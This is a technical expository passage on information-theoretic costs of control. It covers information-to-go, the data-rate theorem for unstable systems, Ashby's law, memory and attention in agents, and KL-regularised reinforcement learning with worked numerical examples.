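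Tishby and Polani chose this total because they wanted to describe the agent and its environment as one system. They planned to develop a version for the agent alone later. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, give two reasons for not using information-to-go as a measure of an agent's mental effort. The measure includes the environment's bits, and it leaves out the first decision because it takes the first action as given. They add that minimising the combined total favours short routes and keeps the agent heading towards its goal even when information use is heavily penalised.

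How much information a shorter route saves depends on where the count stops. If it stops at the goal, each step saved also saves 4 bits in the 16-cell maze. If it continues after the agent arrives, each time step spent at the goal also adds 4 bits, because staying there is as predictable as a move. The environment's part is then the same for every route and doesn't affect the comparison. The nearly random walk that Tishby and Polani report at low β fits the second way of counting.

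### Perfectly adapted environments

So far, the agent has adapted to a fixed environment. Tishby and Polani also consider the reverse, and ask which transition probabilities would minimise the free energy for a given reward. Looking at the environment's part of a single step, the answer is again an exponential:

P(s′|s,a) = p̂(s′) exp[βR(s,a,s′)] / Z(s,a).

They call an environment with these probabilities perfectly adapted. Suppose an action can lead to a warm place with reward 0 or a cold place with reward −1, and the two are equally likely under the prior. At β = ln 4, the action leads to the warm place 80% of the time in the perfectly adapted environment.

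Rearranging the formula shows what is special about this case:

ln [P(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′)] = βR(s,a,s′) − ln Z(s,a).

For a given state and action, the information gained from the next state increases linearly with the reward. Any information that helps predict the future is therefore also relevant to reward, and in that sense valuable. Tishby and Polani see this as a generalisation of Kelly's gambler, who can use every bit he receives over his wire to increase the growth rate of his capital.

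Most environments aren't perfectly adapted. Suppose the colour of the mouse's next piece of cheese depended on the colour of the present one. The mouse could learn to predict colours, but this wouldn't help it find cheese. In a perfectly adapted environment, a feature that doesn't affect reward must follow the prior whatever the present state and action are, so there is nothing about it to predict.

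Some researchers have proposed that organisms try to gather as much information about their future as possible. In a perfectly adapted environment, this would amount to maximising reward. Tishby and Polani mention the further hypothesis that evolution might gradually make rewards and environments fit each other in this way, but they leave open how closely any real environment meets this condition. The condition is demanding because the formula contains β, and an environment that is perfectly adapted at one value of β generally won't be at another.

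### Looking ahead across the lily pads

Van Dijk and Polani adopted the recursive form of information-to-go but counted only the agent's own information. Their look-ahead information for a state s is

L(s) = H(A) − H(A|S=s) + the average of L(s′) over the next state.

The difference between the entropies is the information that the agent uses in state s, and L(s′) covers the rest of the route. The look-ahead relevant information is the smallest L(s) among policies that reach the required performance. The method for finding it updates the values, the look-ahead information and the policy in turn, much like the single-step method.

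They tested it on an agent that has to cross a flooded landscape of 40 × 17 cells from west to east. The agent always jumps one column east, and chooses whether to go straight, or diagonally to the north or south. Each jump costs 1, or 10 if the agent has fallen into open water. There are four ways across:

- A northern strip of land, which is dry all the way.
- Two strips of lily pads. A jump from a pad lands one cell too far north or south half the time, so the agent has to watch its position to stay out of the water.
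- A southern strip of land, which ends in a line of water that the agent can't avoid.

An agent can stay dry by crossing on the northern land or on either strip of lily pads, and all three routes take the same number of jumps. The land route requires less information because several actions are usually optimal at each point, whereas on the pads only one is.

Van Dijk and Polani compared three methods. The original single-step method, which assumes all states are equally likely, gave 0.86 bits per jump for optimal performance. When they recalculated this with the states the agent actually visited, the true figure was 1.07 bits. The method also gave wrong results at low information, where more bits appeared to make the agent perform worse. This can't be right, because an agent can ignore extra information. Checks suggested that the algorithm had got stuck.

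The second method recalculated the state probabilities after every change in the policy. This removed the strange dip in the curve but lowered the optimal figure by only 0.03 bits. Looking ahead lowered it to 0.78 bits per jump, about 25% less than with the single-step method, at the same level of performance. A crossing takes 39 jumps, so the reduction of 0.26 bits per jump adds up to about 10 bits.

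Most of the saving came from the northern half of the landscape. Without looking ahead, the agent was as likely to take the northern lily pads as the northern land. With look-ahead, it took the land whenever it could. It needed more information during its first five jumps to make sure it reached the land, but less afterwards because the route was easier.

When the agent didn't have to perform optimally, the advantage of looking ahead fell to about 10% with a modest loss of reward and then vanished. At the lowest values of β, looking ahead was slightly worse. Van Dijk and Polani suggest that the algorithm may have stopped at a local minimum, or that their formula may not fully capture how a decision affects the information needed later. They conclude that neither the single-step method nor looking ahead finds the true optimum in every case. An agent that looks ahead also has to keep track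 of its estimates of the information it will need later, and the 0.78 bits don't include this. Van Dijk and Polani think this extra effort may outweigh the saving for an agent that only needs to do reasonably well.

### The same distance, but more bits

Archer and colleagues took the agent's part of information-to-go and added back the first decision. Their Decision Information is the sum of log₂ [π(a|s)/p̂(a)] over the whole route, where p̂(a) is how often the agent takes each action before it reaches the goal. Unlike Tishby and Polani's prior, p̂(a) gives more weight to places the agent visits more often.

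In a 5 × 5 grid with moves in four directions, an agent that takes shortest routes needs 5.42 bits to go from a corner to the centre, but only 1.42 bits to go from the centre to the same corner. Both journeys take four steps. An agent heading for a corner needs only two of the four moves, and the walls stop it from going too far. An agent heading for the centre may need any of the four moves, depending on where it is in the grid.

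The number of bits an agent needs for a single step can also depend on what it does elsewhere. Archer and colleagues put the goal halfway between the centre and the lower right corner, so most routes to it go down or to the right. From the cell just above the goal, the agent needs 1.35 bits to step down onto it. From the cell just below, it needs 3.22 bits to step up. Both cells are one step from the goal, and in each only one of the four moves is right. Stepping up takes more information because the agent goes up in only about 11% of its decisions, compared with about 39% for down, so going up departs further from its usual behaviour.

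In a larger grid with diagonal moves, Archer and colleagues combined the number of steps and the information needed into a kind of distance between cells. As they gave information more weight, the four corners drew closer together, although they are the farthest apart in steps. This happens because a poorly informed agent can drift into a corner by bumping along the walls, which only takes extra time. If bumping into a wall carried a penalty, the walls and corners would tend to move farther away instead.

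### Rewards that depend on the last action

In all of these models, the reward for a move depends on the current state, the action and the next state, and sometimes also on what the agent did before. For example, Abin, Gohari and Eckford (2026), in *Subjective Distortion*, consider bacteria that must guess which sugar will be available and express the right gene to digest it. A wrong guess lowers the reward, but so does starting up the machinery for a new sugar.

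In Abin and colleagues' model, the environment takes a new state x at each step, independently of its past and of the agent. The agent's action y has a cost d(x,y,y₋), where y₋ is the agent's previous action. The aim is to find R(D), the fewest bits per step the agent needs to keep its average cost at or below D. The exact formula for R(D) involves infinitely long sequences and is generally impossible to compute, so they derive upper and lower bounds.

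We get an upper bound on R(D) by letting the agent choose each action by a fixed random rule that depends on x and y₋. Such a rule takes I(X;Y|Y₋) bits per step, the information between state and action when the previous action is known. R(D) is no higher than the number of bits per step that the best such rule takes. Rules that ignore y₋ give a simpler and usually weaker upper bound.

One lower bound comes from an easier problem, in which the agent may pretend at every step that its previous action was whichever one suits it best. This is an ordinary rate-distortion problem, and the real task needs at least as many bits. Another lower bound uses the largest difference the previous action can make to the cost. If the previous action makes no difference, this bound and the upper bound both equal the ordinary rate-distortion function.

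In their example, a gene is either on or off, and each setting is right half the time. A wrong setting carries a penalty of 1, and switching the gene on adds a penalty of c. The lower bound is the same for every c, because an agent that can pretend its gene was already on never incurs the switching penalty. For an average penalty of 0.2, the bound is 0.278 bits, the same as for the mouse that found its cheese 80% of the time.

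This bound can be very loose. If c = 1, no agent can reach an average cost of 0.2, however many bits it has. The environment changes from "off" to "on" in a quarter of all steps, and each change costs the agent at least 1, either for switching the gene on or for having the wrong setting, so the average cost is at least 0.25. Abin and colleagues describe a tighter bound that makes the agent use its real previous action at every second step, but they leave it out of the comparison.

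They also assume that a genie gives the agent all its information at the start, including information about future states. This matters when the penalty for switching is high. If c = 1.5, an agent should leave the gene on when the sugar disappears for one step, which carries a penalty of 1, and switch it off if the sugar will be gone for longer. A real bacterium doesn't know in advance how long that will be. The figures calculated with the genie are limits on what any agent could achieve, and Abin and colleagues leave to future work the question of how close a simple mechanism can get. The bounds also don't apply directly to a maze, because each action there helps determine the next state.

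## An unstable system: the data rate that control requires

Control engineers have an exact answer for one kind of task in which actions do change the next state: keeping an unstable system within bounds. A broom balanced on a palm is an unstable system, because any tilt grows until the hand moves to correct it. The simplest model is a single number x that changes by

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t),

where u(t) is the controller's action and |a| is greater than 1. If the controller does nothing, x grows by a factor of |a| at every step. A sensor reads x exactly, but it can send the controller only a limited number of bits per step, like a drone that reports to its operator over a poor radio link.

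### Stretching and cutting

Suppose a = 2 and the controller's only information is that x is between −1 and 1. After one step without control, x could be anywhere between −2 and 2, so the range has doubled. Now suppose the sensor uses 1 bit to send the sign of x before the step. If x is positive, 2x is between 0 and 2, and the controller subtracts 1. If x is negative, it adds 1. Either way, x is between −1 and 1 again.

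In general, each step multiplies the range by |a|, and r bits divide it by 2^r. The range grows without limit unless r is at least log₂|a|, which is 1 bit for a = 2 and 0.585 bits for a = 1.5. A sensor that can only send whole bits can average 0.6 bits per step by sending 1 bit in three of every five steps. Over five steps, the range grows by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the three bits divide it by 8.

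Exactly log₂|a| bits are enough only if nothing disturbs the system. Otherwise each disturbance widens the range, and the controller has no bits left over to narrow it again. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) show in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that if the disturbance is at most B at each step and the sensor sends 1 bit, the controller can keep |x| below B/(1 − a/2) in the long run. This bound grows as the spare capacity shrinks, from 4B at a = 1.5 to 20B at a = 1.9. At a = 2, log₂|a| is exactly 1 bit, so there is no spare capacity and no finite bound.

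A cleverer code doesn't help. If the sensor chooses among M messages at each step, then after n steps there are at most Mⁿ possible total corrections, while the distance between any two starting points has grown by a factor of aⁿ. Suppose a = 3, M = 2, and x is equally likely to start anywhere in some interval. After 20 steps, the chance that x is in any given interval of the same length is at most 0.03%, even if the controller knew all the disturbances in advance.

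This result is the data-rate theorem. Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, trace its history. After earlier proofs for a single variable, Tatikonda and Mitter extended it to systems with several variables and bounded disturbances. Nair and Evans then showed that the same rate applies when disturbances have no upper limit and the aim is to keep the average squared deviation finite. A system with several variables has several modes, which are independent patterns of motion, each with its own growth factor λᵢ. The required rate is

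r > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, summed over the modes with |λᵢ| ≥ 1.

A system with growth factors 2, 1.2 and 0.3 therefore needs more than 1 + 0.26 = 1.26 bits per step. The third mode adds nothing because it shrinks without control.

In the mazes, an agent with too little information took longer to arrive, but no controller can keep an unstable system's average deviation finite when the data rate is below the threshold. The threshold doesn't depend on how precisely the controller has to hold x.

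### Large disturbances and single bits

The theorem gives an average rate. If the sensor must choose from the same number of messages at every step, it needs at least a rounded down, plus one. Kostina and colleagues proved that this number is enough even when disturbances are unbounded. Two messages are therefore enough when a is at least 1 but less than 2, and three are needed when a = 2.

If disturbances are unbounded and the sensor always divides the same range in the same way, a disturbance will eventually push x so far outside the range that the controller can't recover, however many bits it receives per step. Earlier methods therefore reserved a message for "out of range", after which the controller searched for x in wider and wider intervals. A sensor with only two messages can't spare one for this.

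Kostina and colleagues solved the problem by having the sensor follow a schedule. It sends the sign of x for a number of steps, then uses one step to report whether x is still inside the expected range. If it isn't, the controller does nothing while the sensor tests larger and larger ranges until one contains x. The same bit can mean "positive" at one step and "in range" at another, so the controller uses its memory to tell which meaning applies.

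The proof that fewer messages can't work assumes that the starting value is spread over a continuous range. Kostina and colleagues give an exception in which the starting value lies in the Cantor set, the set that remains after removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. One bit that picks the left or right piece then cuts the range by a factor of 3. Without disturbances, that is enough to control a system with a = 2.9, which would normally need three messages.

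### What greater precision costs

Now let a normally distributed disturbance with variance W push x at every step. Let D be the average squared error in the controller's estimate of x just after a message. Before the next message arrives, the system multiplies this error by a and the disturbance adds to it, so its variance becomes a²D + W. Reducing the variance of a normal variable by a factor of k takes ½ log₂ k bits. To bring the error back to D, each message must therefore supply

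½ log₂[(a²D + W)/D] = ½ log₂(a² + W/D) bits.

For a = 2 and W = D = 1, this is ½ log₂ 5, or 1.16 bits. The table shows other values of D for the same system. The last column assumes that the controller cancels as much of x as it can, which leaves a times its error plus the new disturbance.

| Error in the estimate (D) | Bits per step | Average squared deviation of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.35 | 1.04 |
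| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 41 |
| 100 | 1.002 | 401 |

As D grows, W/D approaches zero and the rate falls toward log₂|a|, which is 1 bit here. The first bit keeps the deviation from growing without limit, and any further bits improve precision. Even a perfect sensor can't bring the average squared deviation below 1, because the controller can't react to a disturbance before it happens.

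This is the simplest case of linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The system is linear, the disturbances are normally distributed, and the goal is to minimize the sum of squared deviations, optionally plus squared control effort. Kostina and Hassibi show that one can design the communication and the control separately in this setting. The sensor sends only the difference between the true state and the controller's prediction, and the controller acts on its estimate as if it were exact. In one of their examples, a simple code of this kind needed at most half a nat (0.72 bits) more than the theoretical minimum.

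### Directed information

The theoretical minimum in these results is an amount of directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990. For states X₁, X₂, … and actions U₁, U₂, …, it is

I(X→U) = Σₜ I(X₁…Xₜ ; Uₜ | U₁…Uₜ₋₁).

Each term is the new information about the states so far that the current action carries, beyond what earlier actions carried.

Ordinary mutual information between the two whole sequences also includes the influence of actions on later states. Suppose a controller ignores its sensor and tosses a coin to choose each action, and the next state records that action. Anyone who sees the states can read off the actions, so the mutual information is about 1 bit per step, even though the controller uses no information. The directed information is zero because the states up to a given step depend only on earlier tosses. Unlike information-to-go, directed information also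 leaves out how predictably the environment responds.

*LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (Tanaka, Esfahani and Mitter, 2015) also gives a practical reason for using directed information. When the sensor sends binary codewords, the minimum directed information is a tight lower bound on the data rate needed for a given level of performance.

Until recently, this link between directed information and data rates covered linear systems but not nonlinear ones in general. Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, proved a version for both. Let F be the smallest directed information per step with which any policy can keep the average cost within a given limit over n steps. The smallest average number of transmitted bits per step, R, then satisfies

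F ≤ R ≤ F + log₂(F + 3.4) + 2 + 1/n.

The two limits are relatively close only when F is large. If F is 100 bits, the upper limit is about 9% higher than the lower one over a long run, but if F is 1.16 bits, R could be anywhere from 1.16 to about 5.35. The proof shows only that a suitable code exists, and Atay and colleagues do not construct a practical one.

The sum over unstable modes also applies when the goal is to hold a nonlinear system at an equilibrium point. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that one can apply the formula to the linear system that approximates the nonlinear one near that point. This result does not cover keeping the system inside a larger region or stabilising it from any starting point.

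### How much uncertainty sensing can remove

Ashby's law of requisite variety covers regulation more generally. Ashby imagined a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response the regulator can make, and each entry is the resulting outcome. He assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so different disturbances met with the same response always lead to different outcomes. Whatever rule the regulator follows, the number of possible outcomes is then at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With eight disturbances and two responses, at least four outcomes remain possible.

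The law also has a form in bits. Under Ashby's assumption, the response R and the outcome E together identify the disturbance D, so

H(E) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R).

The eight disturbances have 3 bits of entropy if they are equally likely. A regulator with two responses can remove at most 1 bit, which leaves 2 bits, or four equally likely outcomes. Having many responses doesn't help a regulator that can't detect the disturbance, because I(D;R) is then zero.

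In 2000, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a bound that also allows for actions that reduce uncertainty by themselves. Let X be the state before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards and C the controller's choice of action. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C),

where ΔH(open) is the largest reduction in entropy that any fixed action can achieve from any starting distribution. The reason is short. Once the controller has chosen an action, the remaining uncertainty about the state is H(X|C), which is H(X) − I(X;C). The chosen action can then reduce this by at most ΔH(open). Ashby's law is the case in which no fixed action reduces uncertainty, with the disturbance as X and the outcome as X′.

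Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Neither action reduces the entropy by itself. With a sensor that is right 80% of the time, the controller can get the switch off 80% of the time. The entropy then falls from 1 bit to 0.722, and the reduction of 0.278 bits equals the information the sensor supplies. If the controller also had a reset button that always turned the switch off, it could remove the whole bit without sensing anything. The walls in Polani's grid help a blind agent reach the corner in a similar way.

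The same inequality also gives the data-rate theorem. The entropy of a continuous variable spread evenly over a range is the logarithm of the range's length. Under any fixed action, the unstable system stretches this range by a factor of |a|, so ΔH(open) is −log₂|a|. To stop the entropy from growing, the controller must therefore receive at least log₂|a| bits per step.

Entropy measures only how predictable the outcome is. A switch stuck in the wrong position also has zero entropy, so these bounds show how much information a precise goal requires but don't guarantee that an agent with that much information will reach it.

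### When memory replaces sensing

The sensors so far have read the state exactly. Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, study agents whose sensors show only part of the state or make mistakes. Their basic agent is reactive, which means that it acts on its latest observation O and remembers nothing. It minimises

average cost + (1/β) × I(O;A).

Memory makes planning much harder, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Fox and Tishby therefore treat the agent's memory as part of the outside world, like a notepad, so that reading it is a kind of sensing and writing in it is a kind of action. They split each time step in two. In the first half, the agent reads its old note and its sensors and writes a new note. In the second half, it reads the new note and acts. This turns an agent with memory into a reactive agent in a larger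 world, and the same penalty applies to information from its notes as to information from its sensors.

In the smallest example, a world has two states, left and right, and the agent's sensor gives no information about which one it is in. Each of its two actions sends it to one of the states, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever it changes state. Without memory, an agent with a fixed policy can do no better than choose each action with equal probability, which earns half the possible reward. An agent that remembers its last move can alternate and earn all of it, using 1 bit per step.

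The agent could use a clock instead of a memory, going right on even steps and left on odd ones. Fox and Tishby also count the information that the time gives about the action. The best policy then changes qualitatively at β = 1. Suppose the agent goes right with probability ½ + ε on even steps and ½ − ε on odd ones. It changes state with probability ½ + 2ε², and for small ε it uses about 2ε² nats from the clock. The gain in reward and the information used grow at the same rate, so even a slight tendency to alternate is worthwhile if β is above 1, but not if it is below.

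Below β = 1, the agent should ignore the clock. Above it, the best policy alternates, more reliably as β grows. At β = 1.1 the agent goes right on about 75% of even steps and 25% of odd ones, and at β = 2 on about 98% and 2%. The change from a constant policy to a periodic one is abrupt, but the probabilities change continuously. Above β = 1, the constant coin-tossing policy still satisfies the equations, but it is unstable, because the slightest deviation leads Fox and Tishby's algorithm to the alternating policy.

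Fox and Tishby found two such changes for a robot that carries items from the left end of a corridor to the right. Its actions succeed 80% of the time. One sensor reports which end it is at, with 88% accuracy, and another reports whether it is carrying something, with 70% accuracy. At low β, the robot acts fairly randomly and relies on its sensors. Once it acts reliably enough, the time becomes a better guide to whether it is loaded than the load sensor, and the best policy starts to repeat every two steps. At a higher β, the time also becomes a better guide to its location than the location sensor, and the policy repeats every four steps. In the limit of high β, the robot unloads on schedule even if its sensors show that it is empty or at the wrong end.

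These are the best policies that the algorithm found, but they may be only locally best. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes one way this can happen. An agent has no reason to attend to information that it doesn't use, and it can't start using that information without attending to it. A method that alternates between improving attention and improving action may therefore leave a useful sensor unused.

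### The smallest internal system

One can also ask, without measuring in bits, what an agent needs to keep track of. In *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, Sakcak, Weinstein, LaValle and colleagues look for the smallest internal system that can carry out a given policy. An internal system is a set of internal states with a rule for moving between them after each observation, and the policy assigns an action to each state. They use "information" in an older sense from game theory, for what a player knows when choosing a move, and their method needs no probabilities.

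Sakcak and colleagues start with a policy that may depend on everything the robot has observed so far. Two histories can share an internal state if the policy assigns them the same action now and after any further observations that could follow both. Merging as many histories as this rule allows gives the smallest system, which they prove is unique.

In one example, a robot moves through four cells. The second cell is to the right of the first, the third is above the second, and the fourth, the goal, is to the right of the third. The robot doesn't know where it started, and its sensor detects only whether it has reached the goal. It can still get there by going right, up, and right again, stopping as soon as it reaches the goal. The first and third moves are both to the right, but the robot needs a different internal state for each because it has to go up after the first.

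Each internal state in this example corresponds to a set of cells where the robot might be. Before the first move, the robot could be in any cell except the goal. If it hasn't reached the goal after going right, it must be in the second cell. Sakcak and colleagues relate this to the Good Regulator Theorem, which Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970. Roughly, the theorem is that a successful regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates. The robot's internal states form such a model, even though nobody put a map into them.

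A robot with several tasks needs an internal system that distinguishes every pair of histories that any of its policies has to tell apart. Even for a single task, the smallest system depends on the policy, so another policy that completes the task might need fewer internal states. Sakcak and colleagues leave it to future work to describe all the policies that complete a task and compare the systems they require.

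## A charge for leaving a default policy: KL-regularised reinforcement learning

Relevant information and information-to-go both compare an agent's action in each state with its own average behaviour. That average changes whenever the policy does, so the algorithms have to keep recomputing it. In 2012, Jonathan Rubin, Ohad Shamir and Naftali Tishby proposed a simpler method, InfoRL, which fixes a default policy ρ(a|s) in advance and penalises the agent for departing from it.

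Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues (2023), in *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, use this method to study navigation. The charge in state s is the control information,

ΔI(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)],

which is the KL divergence of the agent's policy from the default. As an example they take a traveller who goes north at every junction. The control information is zero if the default is also to go north. If the default picks each of the four directions equally often, it is 2 bits per junction. It is very high if the default nearly always goes some other way, and infinite if the default never goes north.

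### The soft Bellman equation

Let V_β(s) be the total reward the agent expects from state s onward minus the total charge, where each nat of control information costs 1/β units of reward. Define the matching value of an action as

Q_β(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + V_β(s′)].

The value of a state under a policy π is then

V_β(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) { Q_β(s,a) − (1/β) ln [π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)] }.

The argument used for a single choice gives the best policy:

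π*(a|s) = ρ(a|s) exp[βQ_β(s,a)] / Z(s).

Here Z(s) again makes the probabilities add up to one. Putting this policy into the equation above gives

V_β(s) = (1/β) ln Σₐ ρ(a|s) exp[βQ_β(s,a)].

This is the soft Bellman equation. An ordinary planner gives each state the value of its best action. The soft version gives the best action most of the weight when β is high, and approaches the average action value under the default policy ρ as β falls to zero. Because ρ never changes, an algorithm only has to alternate between computing Q_β from V_β and V_β from Q_β.

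In the five-cell corridor with the goal in the middle, suppose the default is a coin toss and one bit costs as much as one step, so β = ln 2. With z(s) = exp[βV_β(s)], and z = 1 at the goal, the soft Bellman equation becomes

z(near) = ¼ [1 + z(end)]
z(end) = ¼ [z(near) + z(end)].

The solutions are 3/11 and 1/11. The best policy heads for the goal 11 times in 12 from a neighbouring cell, but only three times in four from an end cell. A wrong move from an end cell bumps into the wall and wastes a step, while a wrong move from a neighbouring cell also takes the agent farther from the goal, so the agent uses more bits in the neighbouring cells.

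On average, this agent takes 1.88 steps and uses 0.79 bits per journey, for a total of 2.67. The total is 3 for an agent that always heads for the goal and 5 for the coin-tosser.

Raising β from zero traces a curve of reward against control information, as in the earlier cases. As Lancia and colleagues explain, the curve starts at the highest reward an agent can get without leaving the default policy. It ends at whichever of the shortest routes needs the least control information.

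### Protection against wrong rewards

A soft policy sometimes takes actions with lower estimated value. This randomness gives the agent some protection when the rewards might be wrong, though it looks wasteful if the agent knows them exactly.

Suppose going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, the default is a fair coin, and β = ln 3. The soft policy goes left 75% of the time. Now let an adversary subtract an amount c(a) from the reward for each action, subject to the limit

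Σₐ ρ(a) exp[βc(a)] ≤ 1.

To make one action worse, the adversary has to make the other better. The most it can take from an agent with policy π is the charge, (1/β) D(π‖ρ). Maximising reward minus the charge is therefore the same as maximising the reward the agent can be sure of. An agent that always goes left can be sure of only 0.37. Against the soft policy, the adversary's best move is to lower the reward for going left by 0.37 and raise the reward for going right by 0.63. The agent then gets 0.63 whichever action it picks.

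*Future Information Minimization as PAC Bayes regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, a talk on the same approach, draws on a theorem by David McAllester for a statistical argument. Suppose a planner has n independent, noisy surveys of the rewards in a maze with reliable moves, and scores the loss of each possible route on each survey from 0 to 1. In one common form of the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

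true loss ≤ measured loss + √{ [K + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n },

where K is the policy's control information for the whole route, in nats. With 100 surveys and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.17 for the default policy itself, 0.28 for a policy that uses 10 nats and 0.53 for one that uses 50. A policy can fit the accidents of a particular set of surveys only by departing a long way from the default, and the bound allows for that.

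The theorem holds only if the planner chooses the default before seeing the surveys, and a margin of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1 guarantees very little. As given here, both results also deal with errors in the rewards and assume that the agent is right about where its moves lead. They show that a KL charge has a useful property, but other charges might have it too. They therefore don't establish Tishby's (2010) stronger claim that Shannon's measures are the only consistent way to trade information against future reward.

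### Steering a system off its natural course

The equations for z in the corridor are linear, so they can be solved without searching over policies. Emanuel Todorov based a method called linearly solvable control on this fact.

Todorov's agent doesn't choose actions. It chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, u(s′|s), and the default is the system's passive dynamics, p(s′|s), which describe what happens if the agent leaves it alone. At each step the agent pays a cost q(s) for being in state s, plus the KL divergence of u from p. If z(s) is the exponential of minus the total expected cost from s, then under the best control

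z(s) = exp[−q(s)] Σₛ′ p(s′|s) z(s′),
u*(s′|s) ∝ p(s′|s) z(s′).

For a raft on a river, the passive dynamics are how the raft drifts with the current, and the charge measures how hard the crew steers against that drift.

The method assumes that an agent can make any next state as likely as it wants, provided the state could also occur passively. This is realistic in the corridor, where every move succeeds, so choosing a move amounts to choosing the next cell. The assumption fails for a robot whose wheels slip one time in five, because the robot can't choose not to slip. Tishby and Polani also point out that Todorov's approach aims to turn the Bellman equation into a problem of minimising KL divergence, whereas they keep the Bellman equation and study the information itself.

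Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun arrived at the same exponential rule from thermodynamics. In their account, a decision-maker starts with the default, much as a physical system starts in equilibrium, and changing its behaviour takes work. Reward minus the charge corresponds to a difference in free energy, and β to an inverse temperature. If an outcome x has prior probability p₀(x) and utility U(x), its value is

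(1/β) ln Σₓ p₀(x) exp[βU(x)].

The formula covers different attitudes to uncertainty, depending on β. A lottery that pays 10 or nothing with equal chance is worth close to its average, 5, when β is near zero. At β = 1 it is worth 9.3, close to the best outcome, and at β = −1 it is worth 0.7, close to the worst. A positive β suits an agent's own choices, because the agent can use information to make good outcomes more likely. For chance events that it can't influence, the average is the right value unless the agent has reason to be cautious. An agent may therefore need one value of β for its decisions and another for the environment.

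### Success as an observation

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, obtains the soft Bellman equation from probability theory alone. The method adds an imaginary observation O to every time step, which is 1 if the step was "optimal". Its probability is defined as

p(O = 1|s,a) = exp[r(s,a)],

where r is the reward, scaled so that it is never positive. Instead of asking which action is best, one supposes that every remaining step turned out to be optimal and asks which action the agent probably took. Bayes' rule gives the answer. If moves always have their intended results and the default is uniform, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a route with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely.

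The calculation works backward from the last step. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the probability that all steps from s onward are optimal, and let Q(s,a) be the same quantity when the agent begins with action a. These quantities obey the soft Bellman equation with β = 1, because scaling the rewards now has the same effect as changing β. Levine treats control as inference so that the approximate methods statisticians have developed for inference can be used for control.

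If moves have random results, however, the inference gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + ln Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) exp[V(s′)],

while the soft Bellman equation for control has the plain average of V(s′) in place of the logarithm. Levine calls the resulting values optimistic, because one very good outcome can dominate the sum even if other outcomes are likely and terrible. An agent that relies on them seeks out risk.

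Suppose a hiker can walk around a frozen lake, for a reward of −3, or cross the ice. Half the time the ice holds and the reward for crossing is −1, and half the time it breaks and the reward is −20. The average reward for crossing is −10.5, so the hiker should walk around. Under naive inference, however, crossing has a value of −1.7, and the hiker crosses 79% of the time. Naive inference assumes that the trip went well, in which case the ice almost certainly held, and it treats this luck as something the hiker can bring about. In Ortega and Braun's terms, it applies β = 1 to the ice as well as to the hiker.

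Levine repairs this with variational inference, which looks for the closest approximation to the posterior within a restricted family. Let the approximation have a policy π and transition probabilities q(s′|s,a). Finding the best fit means maximising the average over the route of

Σₜ { r − ln [π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)] − ln [q(s′|s,a)/P(s′|s,a)] }.

In naive inference q can differ from P, so the agent can in effect assume good luck, subject to a penalty in nats. Setting q = P fixes this. The last term disappears, the objective becomes reward minus control information, and the average of V(s′) replaces the optimistic formula. The hiker then crosses the ice about once in 1,800 trips.

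A second objection concerns tasks that the agent doesn't yet know. Levine counts exploration among the framework's advantages, since a policy with high entropy tries many different actions. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference (2020)* argues that the framework falls short as a way to learn in an unknown system, because acting randomly isn't the same as trying to find something out.

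An agent has 100 plays on two slot machines. The first pays 1 every time. The second pays either 3 every time or −3 every time, with equal probability, and a single play reveals which. If the agent tries the second machine first and then plays the better one, its expected total is 198, compared with 100 for playing only the first. But the second machine's average payment is 0, so a soft policy based on average rewards, with β = 5, plays it about once in 150 plays. An agent following that policy would finish all 100 plays without trying the second machine about half the time.

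One reply is to include the agent's beliefs in the state, so that learning about a machine is a transition like any other. Solving the soft Bellman equation is then enough to show that the second machine is worth trying. This is correct in principle, but the number of possible beliefs grows so quickly that the calculation is feasible only for small problems.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* proposes a different reply, called K-learning, and relates it to Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and does whatever is best in that world, so it would try the second machine on the first play half the time. K-learning applies the logarithm-of-exponentials formula to the agent's beliefs about the rewards. At β = 5, this gives the second machine a value of 2.9 per play, so the agent will almost certainly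 try it at once. The same optimism was a mistake on the ice, where one safe crossing doesn't make the next any safer, but it is useful here because one play removes the uncertainty for good.

### What the charge measures

The control information of a policy is in bits, but it isn't always information about the state. Suppose the default ρ(a) is the same in every state, and write p(a) for how often the agent takes each action overall. Then

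log₂ [π(a|s)/ρ(a)] = log₂ [π(a|s)/p(a)] + log₂ [p(a)/ρ(a)].

Averaging both sides over the states the agent visits and the actions it takes gives

average charge = I(S;A) + D(p(a)‖ρ(a)).

The first part is the policy information. The second part is how far the agent's overall mix of actions differs from the default, a difference the agent can produce without sensing anything.

If the goal is at the left end of the corridor, "always go left" is an optimal policy. With a coin-toss default, the charge is 1 bit per step. The policy information is zero, so the whole charge comes from a fixed preference that the default lacks.

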